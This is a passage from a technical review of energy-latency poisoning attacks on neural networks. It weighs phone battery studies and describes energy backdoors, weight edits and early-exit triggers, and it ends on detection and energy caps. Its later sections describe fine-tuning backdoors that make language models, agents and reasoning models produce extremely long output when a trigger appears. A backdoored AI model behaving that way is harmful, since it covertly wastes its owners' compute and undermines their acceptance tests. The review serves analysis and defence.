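- B sends 3 − 10 + 6 = −1.
- C sends 7 − 4 − 6 = −3.

The server adds these up and gets 12, the same as 2 + 3 + 7, so it can compute the mean of 4. It can't compute the median (3), drop the highest value (7) or detect that C sent more than the others, because it receives each value only with the random numbers added. Clients therefore have to clip their updates on their own devices before adding the random numbers. A malicious client could skip this step unless the protocol makes every client prove that its update is within the limit.

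Privacy and robustness therefore conflict here. One compromise is to divide the clients into groups, securely sum the updates within each group, and take the median of the group averages. The server then sees only group totals, but a malicious client affects its whole group's average. The median works only if most groups have no malicious clients. With 20 clients in five groups of four, three malicious clients in different groups leave only two clean groups.

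Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates but not the global model, which the server needs to see before sending it out. After each round, the server can run the model on a few images, count the non-zero activations, and compare the count with that of any earlier version. If the count jumps, the server can't tell which client was responsible, but it can go back to the previous round's model and pick a different set of clients.

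## What has been measured on phones and other ordinary processors

Two small studies from 2023 report that sponge poisoning slowed inference or drained the battery faster on ordinary phones. These results are unexpected because a processor that does not skip zeros performs the same operations for a clean model and a poisoned one, so inference time should hardly change.

### A 13% slowdown on two phones

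Paul and Kourtellis (2023), in *Poster: Sponge ML Model Attacks of Mobile Apps*, compared clean and poisoned models on a Nexus 5 from 2013 and a Samsung S20 from 2020. They trained ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, in PyTorch on a server with CIFAR10. They then converted each model to ONNX, then to TensorFlow, and finally to TensorFlow Lite, which runs models on phones. The final version was quantised, meaning it stored its numbers in fewer bits. In each run, the phone started with a full battery and the screen off, and classified at least 2,000 test images. They repeated each set-up 20 times.

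On average, the poisoned models took 13% longer and drained the battery 15% faster. The differences were small for MobileNetV2 on the S20 and substantial on the Nexus 5, so Paul and Kourtellis conclude that the attack works better on low-end devices. They found no significant difference in processor or memory use.

Paul and Kourtellis assume the attacker is an app with root access, which gives it full control over the phone's operating system. It either patches the victim's app to train a poisoned model, or replaces the victim's model with one trained on the attacker's server. Such an app could drain the battery in many simpler ways, although a poisoned model might be harder to spot. They present the attack as a threat to federated learning, but they ran no federated training. They measured how phones run a poisoned model and did not test whether a few malicious clients could produce one.

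The 13% increase in running time and the 15% increase in battery use may also be largely the same measurement. The battery figure comes from Battery Historian, a Google tool that analyses Android's logs. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, the other phone study, Wang and colleagues explain that Android cannot measure one app's consumption directly, so it estimates the app's share from how long the app keeps each component busy, often with considerable error. If the 15% is such an estimate, most of it follows from the longer running time. Dividing 1.15 by 1.13 gives 1.02, so average power would have risen by only 2%.

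The battery level would have been too coarse a measure for such short runs. One of Wang and colleagues' phones classified 100,000 images in about 195 seconds, so 2,000 images would take it about 4 seconds. A slower phone running ResNet18 would need longer, but at a discharge rate of 36% per hour, even 100 seconds would use 1% of the battery.

The size of the effect is also surprising. In Cinà and colleagues' simulation of a zero-skipping chip, the stronger attack raised ResNet18's energy use on CIFAR10 by 23%. The increase should be smaller for a whole phone, which also powers parts that poisoning cannot affect. An average increase of 15% would mean that these phones save nearly as much energy from zeros as the simulated accelerator does. The Nexus 5, which showed the largest effect, came out three years before Cnvlutin.

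### Battery readings from two Snapdragon chips

Wang and colleagues tested phones with two Qualcomm processors, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 (Qualcomm's latest at the time) and the older Snapdragon 845. They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 on CIFAR10, using the simulator to choose the attack settings. They then wrote an Android app that ran the 10,000 test images through each model 100 times. They fully recharged the battery before each test and kept the phones in flight mode, with other programs closed and the screen at its dimmest.

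They recorded the drop in battery level and read the battery's current and voltage through Android while the app ran. They reported the first ten passes separately from the later ones because the phones overheated and slowed down. The table shows their results for MobileNetV3 with a poisoned share of 25%. Time, power and energy are for the later passes, and energy is power multiplied by time.

| Processor | λ | Battery drop | Time (seconds) | Mean power (watts) | Energy (kilojoules) |
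|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1 | Clean model | 16% | 2,229 | 6.32 | 14.1 |
| 8 Gen 1 | 1 | 17% | 2,027 | 6.98 | 14.1 |
| 8 Gen 1 | 10 | 20% | 1,933 | 6.98 | 13.5 |
| 8 Gen 1 | 20 | 21% | 2,033 | 7.08 | 14.4 |
| 845 | Clean model | 16% | 1,442 | 3.40 | 4.9 |
| 845 | 1 | 18% | 1,438 | 3.43 | 4.9 |
| 845 | 10 | 19% | 1,438 | 3.44 | 4.9 |
| 845 | 20 | 18% | 1,416 | 3.45 | 4.9 |

On the newer chip, the 8 Gen 1, the battery level dropped 21 percentage points with a poisoned model and 16 with the clean one, a 31% larger drop that suggests a strong attack. However, the current and voltage readings suggest that the attack had almost no effect on energy use. The poisoned models drew 10 to 12% more power on this chip but finished 9 to 13% sooner, so they used between 4% less and 2% more energy than the clean model. On the 845, their energy use stayed within 1% of the clean model's.

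The readings of electric current and battery level differ even for the clean model. Based on the current, the model drew about 1,040 milliampere-hours over the run, which is 23% of the phone's 4,600 milliampere-hour battery, but the battery level fell by only 16%. With λ at 20, the charge drawn rose by less than 4%. The battery level is an estimate that can drift with temperature and age. The current readings also come from software, so neither measure is a reliable reference, but the claim of a large effect depends on the battery level, which is the coarser measure.

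Heat could explain why the poisoned models finished 13% sooner, which poisoning itself does not explain. A phone that starts cooler, or lies in a cooler room, can keep a higher clock speed for longer, so it draws more power and finishes earlier, as the phone with the poisoned models did.

This problem affects the first ten passes much less. In those passes on the 8 Gen 1, the model with λ at 20 took 1% more time, drew 3% more power and used 4% more energy than the clean model. With λ at 10, a milder version of the attack, the model was faster than the clean one and used less energy, so the 4% increase is hard to attribute to the attack.

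MobileNetV2 shows the same disagreement. On the 8 Gen 1, the drop in battery level rose from 16 to 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call this a 20% increase, but it is 25%. Energy calculated from current and voltage was 1% lower for the poisoned model in the later passes. In the simulator, this attack had raised the energy ratio to around 0.94, close to the point where zero-skipping saves nothing. Wang and colleagues say the simulated and measured results are consistent, but only the battery statistics agree with the simulation.

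Wang and colleagues conclude that the newer processor is vulnerable because of its built-in accelerator, and say they cannot draw a firm conclusion about the 845. Paul and Kourtellis instead found that the older phone was affected more. The accelerator is a doubtful explanation because Wang and colleagues also say their results confirm the danger on a platform "with no extra hardware accelerators". If the app ran the models on the ordinary processor cores, the accelerator was not involved.

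The claim has spread despite these doubts. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that research has shown such attacks can effectively drain a phone's battery. They cite two works for this, one of which, by Cinà and colleagues, contains no battery measurement.

### Could software skip the zeros?

Software can skip zeros even on a chip without circuitry for it. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* mentions a convolution algorithm for ordinary processors that exploits activation sparsity. If TensorFlow Lite used a similar algorithm, making zero activations nonzero would slow a model down on almost any phone, including one from 2013.

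Skipping zeros in software adds overhead, though, because the program has to find the zeros and keep track of where the other values are. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that this overhead can cancel the energy savings when the zeros are scattered irregularly. There is therefore little reason to build zero-skipping into a phone library unless most activations are zero.

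According to Qualcomm (2026), TensorFlow, PyTorch's mobile version and ONNX Runtime all use XNNPACK, a library of optimised routines for basic neural network operations. If those routines skipped zero activations, the S20 should have slowed down along with the Nexus 5, unless the two phones ran different routines. Paul and Kourtellis do not name the routines that ran. Timing each layer separately would test whether zero-skipping explains the Nexus 5's slowdown, because losing zeros would slow only the layers that received fewer of them, while heat or a background task would slow every layer.

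### More power from the same operations

The prediction of no effect is more likely to hold for time than for energy. A circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, so the same multiplication can use more or less energy depending on the numbers. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran one matrix multiplication program on an Nvidia A100, changing only the values in the matrices, not their size. Power varied by up to 67%. They found that values also affect the power that ordinary processors use.

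A multiplier circuit uses less energy when it receives successive zeros, because the product stays at zero and much of the circuit doesn't switch. Sponge poisoning makes more of a model's activations non-zero, so it could raise energy use even on a processor that never skips multiplications by zero.

The direction of the effect is not certain, however, because Bhalachandra and colleagues found that the position of the values also matters. Suppose a circuit receives the activations 3, 0, 3, 0. In binary, 3 is 11 and 0 is 00, so two bits switch at every step. If poisoning turns the zeros into ones, the sequence becomes 3, 1, 3, 1, or 11, 01, 11, 01 in binary, and only one bit switches at every step. Scattered zeros may therefore save less energy than long runs of zeros, and replacing them could reduce switching in some circuits.

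The 67% figure also spans very different matrices, measured on a GPU that was doing almost nothing except arithmetic. A phone spends much of its energy on memory and other components, and poisoning changes only some of the values, so an increase of a few per cent seems more realistic than one of 15%.

Drawing more power can slow a chip if it pushes the chip to a power or heat limit. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report that the time a GPU takes for a matrix multiplication depends on the values being multiplied, and that very large multiplications run at clock speeds limited by power. A phone's heat limit could similarly slow inference, but only in runs long enough to heat the phone.

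This explanation predicts higher power first and longer running time second, so it fits Paul and Kourtellis's figures poorly, because their averages imply much longer running time at nearly the same power. It fits Wang and colleagues' first ten passes better, since power rose more than running time at λ = 20, but the lower energy use at λ = 10 remains unexplained. Neither study tests for the effect, which would require changing the values while keeping the program and the temperature the same.

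### Conversion and quantisation

A converter rewrites a model's operations for the phone, and a clean and a poisoned model might end up with different operations. This should not happen if they have the same architecture and go through the same steps, as they did in Paul and Kourtellis's experiment, but a mistake in converting one of the models could still produce a difference unrelated to its activations. Paul and Kourtellis do not report comparing the converted files. Comparing a list of the operations in each would be enough to rule this out.

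Quantisation could also round small activations back to zero, but this would weaken the attack, so it cannot explain a slowdown. TensorFlow Lite has several kinds of quantisation, and some reduce only the weights to 8 bits. Without knowing which kind Paul and Kourtellis used, or how many activations were zero after conversion, we cannot tell how sparse the models on their phones were.

Slow arithmetic on very small numbers is an unlikely cause. Some processors slow down on standard 32-bit numbers below about 10⁻³⁸, but with σ at 0.000001, the energy objective acts most strongly on activations of about 0.0006.

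### Heat and noise

Paul and Kourtellis repeated each set-up 20 times, which averages out random disturbances but does not remove a bias that affects one model every time. For example, if they always ran the clean model first, the poisoned one would have started on a warmer phone. They do not report the order of the runs or how long the phone cooled between them. They also give the averages without a measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how far 13% exceeds the random variation between runs.

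Wang and colleagues took more care over background activity and separated the early passes from the later ones, when the device was hot, but they report only one set of figures for each setting. Their discharge rates are also coarse. On the 8 Gen 1, they are 36, 40, 45 and 51% per hour, which match the values obtained by timing each 1% drop in battery level to the nearest ten seconds. The smallest possible increase between these rates is therefore 11%, from 36 to 40% per hour, and the rise in the median rate from 36 to 45% per hour is only two steps.

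*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), a study of small sensing devices, also found marginal energy differences and a clean baseline that shifted between runs. EvoWeight's power readings are more reliable, but they come from a reconfigurable chip and a different attack.

### GPUs and newer chips

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of sponge poisoning on a GPU, and the general evidence suggests that a standard GPU would slow down very little. Standard GPU programs do not skip zeros, and *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* explains why. A GPU runs its threads in groups, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction together. If half of them have a zero to multiply, they still have to wait for the others to finish, so the group saves no time.

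Special software changes this. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to 1.6 times on an Nvidia A6000 when two language models ran with half of their activations at zero. The GPU was generating text for a single request. Much of the work in that case is fetching weights, and each zero activation means a set of weights doesn't need to be fetched. If an attack eliminated those zeros, the owner would lose the speed-up. Software that always sets the weakest half of the activations to zero would be harder to slow down because it would skip that half however many were nonzero, but the model's answers might get worse.

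The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues cites the two phone studies but no later test of sponge poisoning on a phone. Neither study seems to have been independently replicated. Gu and colleagues also report that te Lintelo and colleagues could not reproduce the original results of sponge examples, a related attack, on image classifiers.

Better measurements are feasible on small computers that report their own power use. *When Spike Sparsity Does Not Translate to Deployed Cost* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a GPU. The program runs ten warm-up inferences, times the next 50, and then runs 200 in a row while a monitor samples the board's input power every tenth of a second. To calculate the energy per inference, the researchers first subtract the baseline power measured during five-second idle periods before and after. The experiment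 tested spiking networks, whose neurons are inactive most of the time, and found that this sparsity did not make them more efficient to run.

The same procedure would work for sponge poisoning if the tester alternated between clean and poisoned models and let the board return to the same temperature before each run. The most useful addition would be a second clean model, trained from different random weights. The difference between the two clean models would show how much variation to expect without an attack. The tester could attribute a poisoned model's extra energy or time to poisoning only if it exceeded that difference.

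## Attacks that use triggers, edited weights or longer computation

Sponge poisoning happens during training, affects every input, and raises energy use and latency by reducing the number of zero activations that a processor can skip. Later attacks differ on at least one of these points. Some raise energy use and latency only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose in advance. Some edit the weights of a trained model instead of interfering with its training. Others make the model compute for longer, which uses more energy and time even on a processor that never skips zeros.

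| Attack | Inputs that cost more | What the attacker changes | Source of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge poisoning | All | Training | Fewer zero activations |
| Energy backdoor | Those with a trigger | Training | Fewer zero activations |
| SkipSponge | All | The finished model | Fewer zero activations |
| Bit flips in a spiking network | All | The model while it runs | More spikes |
| Early-exit backdoor | Those with a trigger | Training | More layers |
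| Output-lengthening poisoning | Those with a trigger, or one kind of request | Training | Longer outputs |

### A backdoor that costs energy

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers to use more energy only when a faint ramp pattern lies over the picture. The attacker is again whoever trains the model, and puts the trigger on fewer than 5% of the training images. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

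E(triggered images) − λ₁ × E(ordinary images) − λ₂ × [L(ordinary images) + L(triggered images)]

As in sponge poisoning, E measures how many neurons fire and L is the cross-entropy loss. The objective rewards firing on triggered images and penalises it on ordinary ones, while the loss terms keep the model accurate on both.

The two energy terms conflict. Raising a neuron's constant makes it fire more often with or without the trigger, which suits sponge poisoning, but a backdoor needs neurons that respond to the trigger itself. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues therefore train in two phases. The network first learns to recognise triggered images as a separate class, then to give them their correct labels again.

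They tested two networks on CIFAR10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using the same kind of simulated energy ratio as Cinà and colleagues.

| Model and images | Ratio, clean model | Ratio, backdoored, no trigger | Ratio, backdoored, trigger | Energy added by the trigger | Accuracy (clean model; no trigger; trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 0.8659 | 0.8629 | 0.8730 | 1.2% | 94.5%; 94.4%; 92.6% |
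| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.8680 | 0.8781 | 0.8900 | 1.4% | 72.9%; 68.0%; 66.1% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 0.8142 | 0.8199 | 0.8313 | 1.4% | 94.4%; 93.2%; 92.0% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.8073 | 0.8231 | 0.8323 | 1.1% | 72.7%; 69.4%; 60.7% |

The trigger raises energy use by less than 1.5% in every case, although Brachemi Meftah and colleagues call the attack highly effective. Sponge poisoning raised ResNet18's energy use on CIFAR10 by 23%. Part of the gap comes from the clean models, since an energy ratio of 0.866 allows an increase of at most 15%. But the trigger also removed a smaller share of the available energy saving on ResNet18, about 7% compared with 69% for sponge poisoning.

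They point to the highest ratios reached by triggered images, but ordinary images reach nearly the same values. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18's maximum was 0.908 with the trigger and 0.905 without it. Nearly uniform images, which need no tampering with the model, also gave higher average ratios on ResNet-18 (0.885 and 0.895) than the trigger. However, such images are easy to spot, and the trigger outperformed them on MobileNetV2.

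The backdoor is harder to notice than sponge poisoning because it barely changes the energy used on ordinary images. On a normal CIFAR10 test set, the backdoored ResNet-18 used 0.3% less energy than a clean one. In the other three cases, the backdoored model used 0.7 to 2.0% more, far less than the differences between clean models. Sponge poisoning raises energy use on ordinary images, so an owner could detect it by measuring energy on a normal test set.

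The drawback of this concealment is that the attacker must keep sending triggered images, as with sponge examples. If a tenth of all inputs carried the trigger and each used 1.2% more energy, total energy use would rise by 0.12%. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored MobileNetV2 was also 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the clean model even without the trigger, so a strict acceptance test might reject it.

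### Editing a finished model

An attacker who can write to a model file doesn't need to train anything. SkipSponge raises biases, the constants added to neurons' sums before ReLU, so that more sums come out positive. It starts with neurons whose sums are mostly negative and checks energy and accuracy after each change. It undoes the change if energy falls or accuracy drops below a limit the attacker sets. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a malicious insider or someone who downloads a popular model and uploads an altered copy to a hosting service.

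The attacker needs sample images to measure how each neuron's sums are distributed. On VGG16 with CIFAR10, using 500 images (1% of the training set) raised energy by 4.0% and lowered accuracy from 91% to 89%. With five images, energy rose by 3.3% and accuracy fell to 88%. These counts cover only the images used to measure the sums. The attacker also needs a way to check accuracy, and te Lintelo and colleagues assume the attacker has one.

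They also ran Cinà and colleagues' published code on the same models, with λ set to 2.5 and a poisoned share of 5%. The table gives their results for the classifiers, listing each accuracy followed by the energy increase. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, MNIST | 99% | 94%, +11.8% | 97%, +8.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 91% | 89%, +4.0% | 86%, +32.6% |
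| VGG16, GTSRB | 88% | 83%, +6.5% | 74%, +25.8% |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 55% | 50%, +3.3% | 44%, +38.6% |
| ResNet18, MNIST | 99% | 94%, +6.7% | 98%, +6.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 92% | 87%, +3.0% | 91%, +22.6% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 93% | 88%, +3.6% | 92%, +13.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 57% | 52%, +1.4% | 54%, +24.8% |

The results from te Lintelo and colleagues are a useful independent check on sponge poisoning. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, they found an increase of 22.6%, close to the 22% that Cinà and colleagues found with the same settings. There is less support for Cinà and colleagues' claim that accuracy holds up, because VGG16 lost 14 percentage points on the traffic signs, where they had reported almost no loss with other settings. VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR10 is uncertain because te Lintelo and colleagues swap the figures for the two attacks elsewhere in their results.

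SkipSponge was much weaker than sponge poisoning on every set of images except the digits. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, with accuracy at 91% under both attacks, SkipSponge raised energy use by 2.1% and sponge poisoning raised it by 22.6%. SkipSponge's best result on the digits came with a drop in accuracy from 99% to 94%, which means about six times as many mistakes.

SkipSponge's largest energy increase in the main comparison was 13.1%, on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Sponge poisoning added only 4.4% on the same network. SkipSponge also did better on networks that generate or alter images, and te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that this is because it checks directly how closely the output resembles the clean model's. Another reason could be that they used a λ of 2.5 for every network, since sponge poisoning might have done better with λ tuned to each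 one.

SkipSponge avoids a full training run but still needs considerable computation. It takes up to four steps on each of the 4,224 constants in the VGG16 layers it targets. If every check used 500 images, the attack could process up to 8.4 million images, compared with 5 million in 100 epochs of training on CIFAR10. However, training also needs a backward pass for each image, which roughly triples the computation, and the attacker may have to repeat training to find a good λ. Most of SkipSponge's gain came from the first few layers, which have few constants and many activations, so much of its computation adds little to the gain.

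SkipSponge's edits are harder to see in the model's activations than those of sponge poisoning. On VGG16 with CIFAR10, sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations in every layer, to more than 99% in some. SkipSponge left the share unchanged in some layers and sometimes raised it by only a few percentage points in others. It also kept the average constant in each layer closer to the clean model's.

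But the comparison is between a 4.0% increase in energy and a 32.6% increase, so a weaker effect explains at least some of the difference. Te Lintelo and colleagues add that only SkipSponge lets an attacker cap the energy increase, but a trainer can do much the same by lowering λ. A fairer test would compare the traces the two attacks leave when they raise energy by the same amount.

They also asked 47 people which attack's pictures looked more like those from a clean image-editing network. About 87% of the answers favoured SkipSponge, but the survey didn't measure how easily an owner would notice the energy use.

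### Models with few zeros to remove

Sponge poisoning, the energy backdoor and SkipSponge all work by removing exact zeros from a network's activations, but language models that use GELU or Swish have few to remove. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Swish multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both factors are positive, so the product is zero only if x is zero or the result is rounded to zero.

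| Sum x | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −0.7 | 0 | −0.169 | −0.232 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.275 | 2.090 |

A chip that skips only exact zeros therefore saves very little on such a model, even a clean one. Te Lintelo and colleagues confirmed this on their own networks by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative sums without setting them to zero. Energy use approached its maximum without any attack.

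They argue that the threat is still practical because research supports ReLU as an excellent choice for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. This argument applies to transformers that use ReLU, but not to those that use GELU or Swish. Rounding might make those models vulnerable too, since 8-bit storage could turn a value like −0.004 into zero. An attacker could then try to push such values away from zero, but there seem to be no published tests of this on a language model.

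### Spiking networks

Zeros matter much more in a spiking neural network. Each neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a spike, a signal with the value 1, when the total crosses a threshold. Otherwise it stays silent, and silence costs almost nothing on hardware built for such networks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, estimate the energy as

energy = synaptic operations × energy per operation

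A spike causes one synaptic operation in every neuron that receives it, so a neuron that feeds 200 others and spikes 10 times causes 2,000 operations. The published figure for Intel's first Loihi chip is 23.6 picojoules per operation, which gives a total of 47.2 nanojoules. Doubling the number of spikes doubles this energy.

EOS, an attack by Yang and colleagues, alters a spiking model's parameters. It uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to lower the thresholds at which neurons fire. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 0.3 at every time step, accumulates it without loss and resets to zero after each spike. Lowering its threshold from 1 to 0.5 makes it spike every second step instead of every fourth, which doubles its energy use.

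Lowering a threshold has much the same effect as raising a constant in SkipSponge, but EOS alters the model later, after deployment, when an acceptance test can no longer catch the change. Raptis and Stratigopoulos list no attack that raises the number of spikes through training.

Their own attacks change only the inputs, not the model. Inputs crafted one at a time raised the number of synaptic operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times, and at least 98% of them kept the same predicted class. A single fixed pattern, combined with every input, raised the number by 1.09 to 1.24 times. Both increases are well above what sponge examples achieved on ordinary image classifiers, so spiking networks seem far more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Training-time attacks on them are therefore worth testing, but the energy figures are estimates from a formula. Extra spikes should matter much less on an ordinary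 graphics processor, where earlier tests found that sparse spiking saved nothing.

### Networks that decide how much to compute

An early-exit network uses less computation on easy inputs. It has a small classifier after each block of layers. If a classifier's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, the network outputs that class and skips the remaining blocks.

*The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes EfficFrog, a backdoor that keeps a network from exiting early when an image contains a trigger. On triggered images, training pushes every classifier except the last toward giving all classes the same probability. With ten classes, each gets 10%, well below an exit threshold of 50%, so the network keeps computing. Equal probabilities serve the attacker best because ten probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be below 10%. On ordinary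 images, training uses the usual loss for every classifier, and the network still exits early.

This objective doesn't train the last classifier to label triggered images correctly, so the attack is designed to preserve accuracy only on ordinary images. Chen and colleagues tested 576 settings and report that performance worsened by more than three times. For one version of VGG19 on CIFAR10, images went through an average of 1.31 blocks before the attack. With the trigger on 5% of the training images, triggered images went through an average of 3.80 blocks. Adding only 100 triggered images to the training data raised the average from 1.31 to 1.71.

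This attack makes the network run extra blocks, so it should slow down phones and graphics processors as well as zero-skipping chips. At most, it can make an input run through the whole network, which every input would do anyway if the owner turned off early exits.

Manipulating a network's exits doesn't always make it less efficient. *Weaponizing the Exit*, a 2026 paper, describes a cloud provider that trains a network to send inputs with a certain private attribute to a particular exit, so that the exit an input takes reveals the attribute. Efficiency stays largely the same because the manipulation mostly affects a small fraction of the inputs. Training for this goal from random weights noticeably lowered accuracy, so the provider first trains a clean network and then fine-tunes it for the attack.

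Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigates backdoors that exploit how the router chooses experts. These backdoors are not energy attacks, and sending a token to a different expert usually adds no arithmetic because the number of experts per token is fixed. However, an attack that sent most tokens to the same expert might raise latency by making them queue.

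### Language models that don't stop writing

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Each token requires another pass through the network, so energy and time grow roughly in proportion to the length of the output, regardless of the activation function. Asking for a very long answer has limited effect. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried 125 such requests on seven models, and average outputs stayed below 2,000 tokens.

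They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. This cost less than a dollar. When asked to repeat something, both models wrote 16,384 tokens, the maximum. With ten clean examples instead, the averages were 489 and 584 tokens. The quality and length of ordinary answers hardly changed.

So poisoned data alone can lengthen outputs, which nobody seems to have shown for sponge poisoning. But the single poisoned example made up 10% of the training data, and the attacker also chose the other nine examples. Someone who added one example to a company's dataset of thousands would have much less influence. The effect also depended on the type of request. Poisoned examples that asked for a long article or a long program produced outputs averaging only 1,432 and 157 tokens, respectively.

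An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its fine-tuning and can train it to give long answers when the input contains a trigger. Gao and colleagues did this with four open models, poisoning 1% of the data. Their most effective version adds a loss term that makes the model less likely to produce the end marker. Triggered answers were on average 107 times as long as ordinary ones on one benchmark and 142 times as long on another.

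These increases depend on the limit of 16,384 tokens. Ordinary answers from one of the models averaged 133 tokens, so with a limit of 1,000, its answers could become at most about 7.5 times as long on average. The attack is easy to notice once it starts, because the answer does not end on its own.

Gao and colleagues extended the attack to agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In at least 90% of tests that included the trigger, the agents got stuck in a loop or on a useless action. One version makes the agent run a command that waits, which takes a lot of time but probably uses very little energy.

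### Reasoning that runs too long

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so an attacker can lengthen these steps while trying to keep the answer correct. If every answer took ten times as many tokens, the owner would notice the increase on the first bill, so these attacks lengthen the steps only when the input contains a trigger.

*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) lets an attacker adjust the output length by changing the strength of the trigger. Its training data pairs stronger triggers with more rounds of redundant checking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a backdoored 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote 135 tokens without the trigger, 315 with a weak one and 458 with a strong one. On harder problems from MATH-500, the figures were 254, 704 and 859.

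The strong trigger also raised the accuracy of the five backdoored models on MATH-500 by 19 to 30 percentage points, probably because fine-tuning on short examples had made them reason too briefly and the extra steps restored some of what they had lost. Yi and colleagues describe normal reasoning as running to thousands of tokens, so the increase from 254 to 859 starts from an unusually low base. The experiment shows good control over length, but it is weaker evidence of how much an attacker could add to a model that already reasons at full length.

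*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger increases, with an attacker who can change only part of the fine-tuning data. In the stronger of two settings, triggered reasoning was 11 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 51 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. Reasoning more than doubled in length in 94% of samples with the backdoor, compared with 20% for an attack that needs no training and inserts a decoy problem into the input.

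Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that the final outputs stay consistent, but their results support this only for some models. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the stronger setting caused no change in accuracy on either set of problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, they report that accuracy changed by −82% on GSM8K, and with another model by −86%. Several of the smaller changes are exact multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that they tested few problems. With so few, they could have missed a real loss of accuracy even where they report no change.

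## Detecting and repairing a poisoned model

To catch sponge poisoning before deployment, an owner has to add another measurement to the acceptance test, such as the share of neurons that fire in each layer or the energy the model uses per inference.

### Counting zeros at delivery

Counting firing neurons is the easier of the two. The owner runs the delivered model on a few hundred ordinary images, records the output of each layer, and divides the number of non-zero values by the total. The ReLU and max pooling layers are the ones to examine. Any computer will do because the count hardly depends on the processor. A few hundred images are enough because the share of zeros varies little between images.

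Energy per inference is closer to what the owner pays for, but it is harder to measure because the reading changes with the chip's temperature and with whatever else the device is doing. Te Lintelo and colleagues note that Shumailov and colleagues found energy readings for image models on a real graphics card unreliable for this reason and wrote a simulator to avoid the problem. Te Lintelo and colleagues also write that none of the zero-skipping accelerators discussed in earlier sponge papers exists as a physical chip, so a simulator may be the only option.

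Firing rates and energy measurements both need a baseline from a clean model with the same architecture, trained on similar data. For firing rates, the baseline is the clean model's rate in each layer. For energy in joules, the clean model must also run on the same chip with the same software and batch size. The energy ratio has less strict requirements because it compares the same model's energy use with and without zero-skipping.

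A strong attack may be visible even when the model's owner has no clean version to compare it with. Te Lintelo and colleagues examined a sponge-poisoned VGG16 in which more than 99% of the activations in some layers were positive. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so it was doing almost nothing in those layers, which should look odd to the owner. Te Lintelo and colleagues conclude that sponge poisoning "could be detected easily". However, they based this on a chart that also showed the clean model, and they did not test a detector with a fixed threshold or count how often it would reject clean models.

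None of these measurements would catch an energy backdoor, unless some of the test images happened to carry the trigger.

### What an energy cap can guarantee

Cinà and colleagues doubt that a limit on energy use would help the owner, because their clean models' energy ratios ranged from 0.627 to 0.767 and an attacker can lower λ to stay under any limit.

The variation between clean models is a problem, and it is wider than Cinà and colleagues' range suggests. Their clean ResNet18 had a ratio of 0.749 on CIFAR10, while the one in the energy-backdoor experiments had a ratio of 0.866. A cap of 0.79 would have separated every clean model from every poisoned one in Cinà and colleagues' main results, but it would have rejected the clean model with the ratio of 0.866.

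The point about staying under the cap is weaker. An attacker who stays under it has also accepted a limit on the damage:

energy increase ≤ cap / clean energy ratio

With a cap of 0.80, ResNet18 on traffic signs (clean ratio 0.767) could use at most 4% more energy than its clean version, compared with 30% without a cap. VGG16 on faces (clean ratio 0.627) could use up to 28% more, compared with 59%. Because the sparsest models start furthest below the cap, a single cap for all models gives the least protection to those whose energy use an attack could raise the most.

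A cap in joules can be useful even if the owner doesn't know how much energy a clean model would use. For example, a camera's designers might allow 60 millijoules per image when a clean model would use 45 and a poisoned one uses 58. The poisoned model stays under the cap and wastes 13 millijoules on every image, but the battery still lasts as long as the designers promised. A cap is therefore a poor way to detect poisoning, as Cinà and colleagues' objection shows, but it can still limit the harm.

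### Finding a baseline without a clean model

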